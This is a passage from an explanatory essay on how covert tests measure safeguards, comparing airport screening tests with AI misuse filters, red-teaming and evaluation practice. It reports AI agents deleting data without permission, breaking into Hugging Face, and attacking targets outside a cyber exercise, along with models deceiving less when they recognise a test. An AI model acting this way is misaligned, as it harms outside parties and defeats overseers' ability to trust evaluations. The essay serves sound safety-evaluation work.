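Comparing two programs can take fewer tests because both can analyse the same images. Suppose that 4 percent of test items get past both programs, 6 percent get past only the first and 1 percent get past only the second. The miss rates are again 10 and 5 percent, but about 220 images are enough. This smaller number is enough only for testing the software, since officers still have to deal with its alarms at a real checkpoint.

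### Filters for AI misuse

Companies that offer AI chatbots try to stop people from using them for things like cyberattacks or biological weapons. They train the model to refuse dangerous requests, and many add a separate program that blocks some requests and answers or flags them, sometimes for employees to review. A tester can send test requests from an ordinary account, much as an undercover passenger carries a test item. Testers can also place undercover orders with DNA synthesis companies to check how well they screen for dangerous sequences.

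The test needs a pass mark set in advance. *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, recommends that developers first state what their safeguards must prevent and which kinds of attacker they are meant to stop. Otherwise a developer could decide after seeing the results that they were good enough.

Dangerous requests are probably rare, so misses are hard to find in ordinary traffic. If a service receives 10 million requests a day and 100 are dangerous, a filter that catches 95 percent of the dangerous requests and flags 0.5 percent of the harmless ones would miss five dangerous requests and raise about 50,000 false alarms a day. Employees who checked 10,000 randomly chosen unflagged requests would have about a one in 200 chance of finding a miss. Testers therefore have to add their own dangerous requests to measure the miss rate, but they can measure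 false alarms on real traffic.

The company's reviewers are part of the system too. At one minute per alarm, reviewing 50,000 alarms would take about 100 people a full working day. If the company employs only ten reviewers, a test of the filter alone will make the whole system look much better than it is.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report published with a new model, gives a real example of a rare event. OpenAI reran 54,218 past tasks and used a monitoring program to flag bad behaviour, such as deleting data without permission. The program raised serious flags in 34 tasks with the new model and 73 with its predecessor. Its highest alarm level is for behaviour that is part of a broader harmful plan. Every alarm at that level has been either false or triggered by an artificial test, so those tests are OpenAI's only evidence that the alarm can detect anything.

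A filter could also stop every dangerous biology request by blocking all biology requests. To keep this from counting as success, *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the research organisation GovAI, recommends that developers publish false alarm rates on harmless requests. GovAI also wants separate results for each product that uses a model, since the safeguards may differ. When OpenAI released a limited preview of an earlier model, it wanted to learn "whether legitimate users can still complete normal work reliably and efficiently", according to a passage quoted in *GPT-5.6 The System Card*.

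The harmless test requests should include difficult ones, such as a hospital laboratory's questions about a dangerous virus. A filter might block these if its examples of harmless biology were mostly school-level questions, even with a low overall false alarm rate.

A filter may also fail on requests unlike those its developers collected. In one test of GPT-6 Astra's resistance to misuse, half of the requests came from an automated attacker that OpenAI had not used to train the model. This is good practice, and developers should report the results separately for each half, because a high score on familiar attacks can hide a low score on new ones.

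OpenAI ran these tests on the model without the additional filters that protect the public version. The results are useful for improving the model, but they don't measure how often the complete system stops misuse. GovAI found the same limitation in current evaluations, which mostly leave out monitoring after release and controls on who can use a model.

### Can suppliers grade their own products?

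Developers have to test their own models, because they can do it early and in the most detail. But they have a commercial reason to prefer good results, and they choose the tests, the grading method and what to publish. OpenAI used its own models as graders for several of GPT-6 Astra's tests. A LessWrong post, *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, argues that one favourable result came from a contrived situation that the model could probably recognise as a test.

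Outside testers are more independent, but they often depend on the developer for access. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, had three days with GPT-6 Astra and could read the model's reasoning on only two of them. The UK institute also reported that limited time had made part of its work less thorough. The Inspector General does not need an airport's permission to test it, and a regulator could similarly require developers to give outside testers a minimum period of access.

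In December 2025 the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* announced that the institute's testers could get past the safeguards of every AI system they had examined. But the time they needed to find a general way around the rules had increased about 40-fold between generations of models, from minutes to several hours. This time is a useful measure of how well a system resists determined attackers, though it also depends on the testers' skill.

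### Why a fixed set of tests goes stale

Attackers change their methods when a defence improves, so a fixed set of tests can understate how many attacks get through. Suppose a filter misses 10 percent of the requests in a test set, and its developer fixes all of those failures. The measured miss rate falls to zero. But if half of real attacks now use new methods, and the filter misses 40 percent of those, the true miss rate is at least 20 percent.

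Old tests can also exaggerate how much a new product improves on its predecessor. OpenAI built the fixed test set for GPT-6 Astra from requests designed to defeat its earlier models. Those models therefore did worse, as OpenAI acknowledged, and the comparison overstates the progress. OpenAI also retired two older tests of whether a model resists malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads, because recent models nearly always passed them.

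Tests should also account for repeated attempts. A person who fails to get a bomb through a checkpoint will probably be arrested, but people can often try again after a chatbot refuses a request. If a filter stops 99 percent of attempts and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of 100 gets through is 63 percent. OpenAI therefore also ran tests in which an automated attacker adapted to the model's answers, and counted the defence as successful only if it withstood all of a given number of attempts.

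Testers can keep a small fixed set of test items for comparisons over time, add new secret items in every round, and give a red team a set number of attempts to find weaknesses. They should report the results of each part separately, to avoid the FAA's mistake of combining easy and hard tests.

### When a model recognises the test

An AI model can recognise that it is being tested, much as a screener can spot the tester. Researchers call this evaluation awareness.

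In 2025, Needham and colleagues gave nine leading models 1,000 transcripts of AI systems at work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. A model's score is the chance that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best score was 0.83, or 0.95 for transcripts in which the AI carried out tasks as an agent. Li and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 12 models and newer transcripts, and the scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. The models partly judged by writing style, since the identity of the AI that wrote a real transcript explained about 11 percent of the variation in their answers.

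These experiments measure whether models can recognise a test when asked, but not whether they think about it unprompted or behave differently as a result. Other evidence suggests that some do. Apollo Research reports in *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* that GPT-5 was less likely to deceive in runs where it showed awareness of being tested. According to Fortune's *‘I think you’re testing me’* (2025), Claude Sonnet 4.5's developer, Anthropic, still considered the model safe after it recognised tests, but called the behaviour an "urgent sign" that tests needed to be more realistic.

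OpenAI reported that Apollo found mentions of being tested in GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning in 41.1 percent of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6 percent at the maximum. Apollo therefore considered the low rate of misbehaviour in its tests to be weak evidence either way. The model may have recognised tests more often than these figures show, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

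Realistic tests make models less likely to recognize that they are being tested, but some still do. When OpenAI reran past tasks in a simulated workplace, GPT-6 Astra mentioned being tested in 9.6 percent of them. The several models that did the original work had mentioned it in 0.76 percent. In tasks where neither GPT-6 Astra nor its predecessor mentioned a test, GPT-6 Astra still had about 57 percent fewer serious flags. Stated awareness of testing therefore can't explain this improvement, although unstated awareness might.

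OpenAI also measured how realistic the simulation was. Another model, shown pairs of real and simulated runs, mistook the simulated run for the real one 42.6 percent of the time. With a perfect simulation, the figure would be 50 percent. Airports could run a similar check by asking officers from other airports to pick out the testers in videos of testers and ordinary passengers.

A screener who is warned of a test will usually do better, but a model that thinks a situation is fake may behave worse because it expects no real harm. In a simulated cybersecurity exercise, the UK institute found that GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out. The model often considered that it might be in a simulation, but the institute could not tell how much this affected the model's actions.

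Screeners may also behave differently in tests to protect their jobs, whereas a model may do so simply because its training rewarded behaviour that suited tests. Researchers can study a model in ways they cannot study a person. Li and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers detected signs of evaluation awareness inside models and changed the models' behaviour by altering those signs. Researchers can also run the same model through the same test thousands of times, changing one detail at a time. A simple filter that only scores requests may have no concept of a test, but it can still do better on test-like requests if its training data resembled them.

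### Cost, disruption and what attackers might learn

If each covert test occupies one tester for two hours, 435 tests take 870 hours, or about 109 working days, before travel and preparation. The TSA's Security Operations office blamed limited resources for its failure to improve local tests, but GAO said standard items and clearer guidance would cost relatively little. Testers can save money by starting with about 75 tests, which is enough to identify most very bad systems. Poor tests can cost more than they save, because they may lead an agency to keep a system that doesn't work.

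Tests can also disrupt live operations. An officer who finds a convincing fake bomb might close the checkpoint, which is one reason to tell the local police and a senior official beforehand. AI tests can affect outsiders too. OpenAI tightened its controls on testing after AI agents in one of its evaluations broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The UK institute avoided this risk by simulating the internet in its cybersecurity exercise, but that made it easier for the model to detect that the situation was artificial.

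The most serious objection is that test results can teach attackers what works. Testers can limit this risk by keeping their methods secret and releasing the results in stages. The people who can fix a weakness, including the supplier, should get the full details immediately. So should every other operator of the same software, because their copies probably have the same weakness. In 2025, restrictions on the Inspector General's finding kept the TSA's own leadership from seeing it. An independent oversight body should get the full report soon afterwards, so that the operator can't quietly ignore it.

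Once a weakness is fixed or a deadline has passed, the public should get the number of tests, the miss and false alarm rates with their margins of error, and whether a retest confirmed the repair. Only the oversight body should be able to extend the deadline. Without a deadline, an operator could keep a bad result secret indefinitely by never fixing the problem. If the weakness still exists at the deadline, publishing an average over many scenarios would help an attacker much less than listing the ones that succeeded.

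Some institutions already do part of this. GAO wrote a classified and a public version of its 2019 report on the TSA's tests. The AI Security Institute suggests that AI developers show outside reviewers their full case that their safeguards work, then publish a redacted version.
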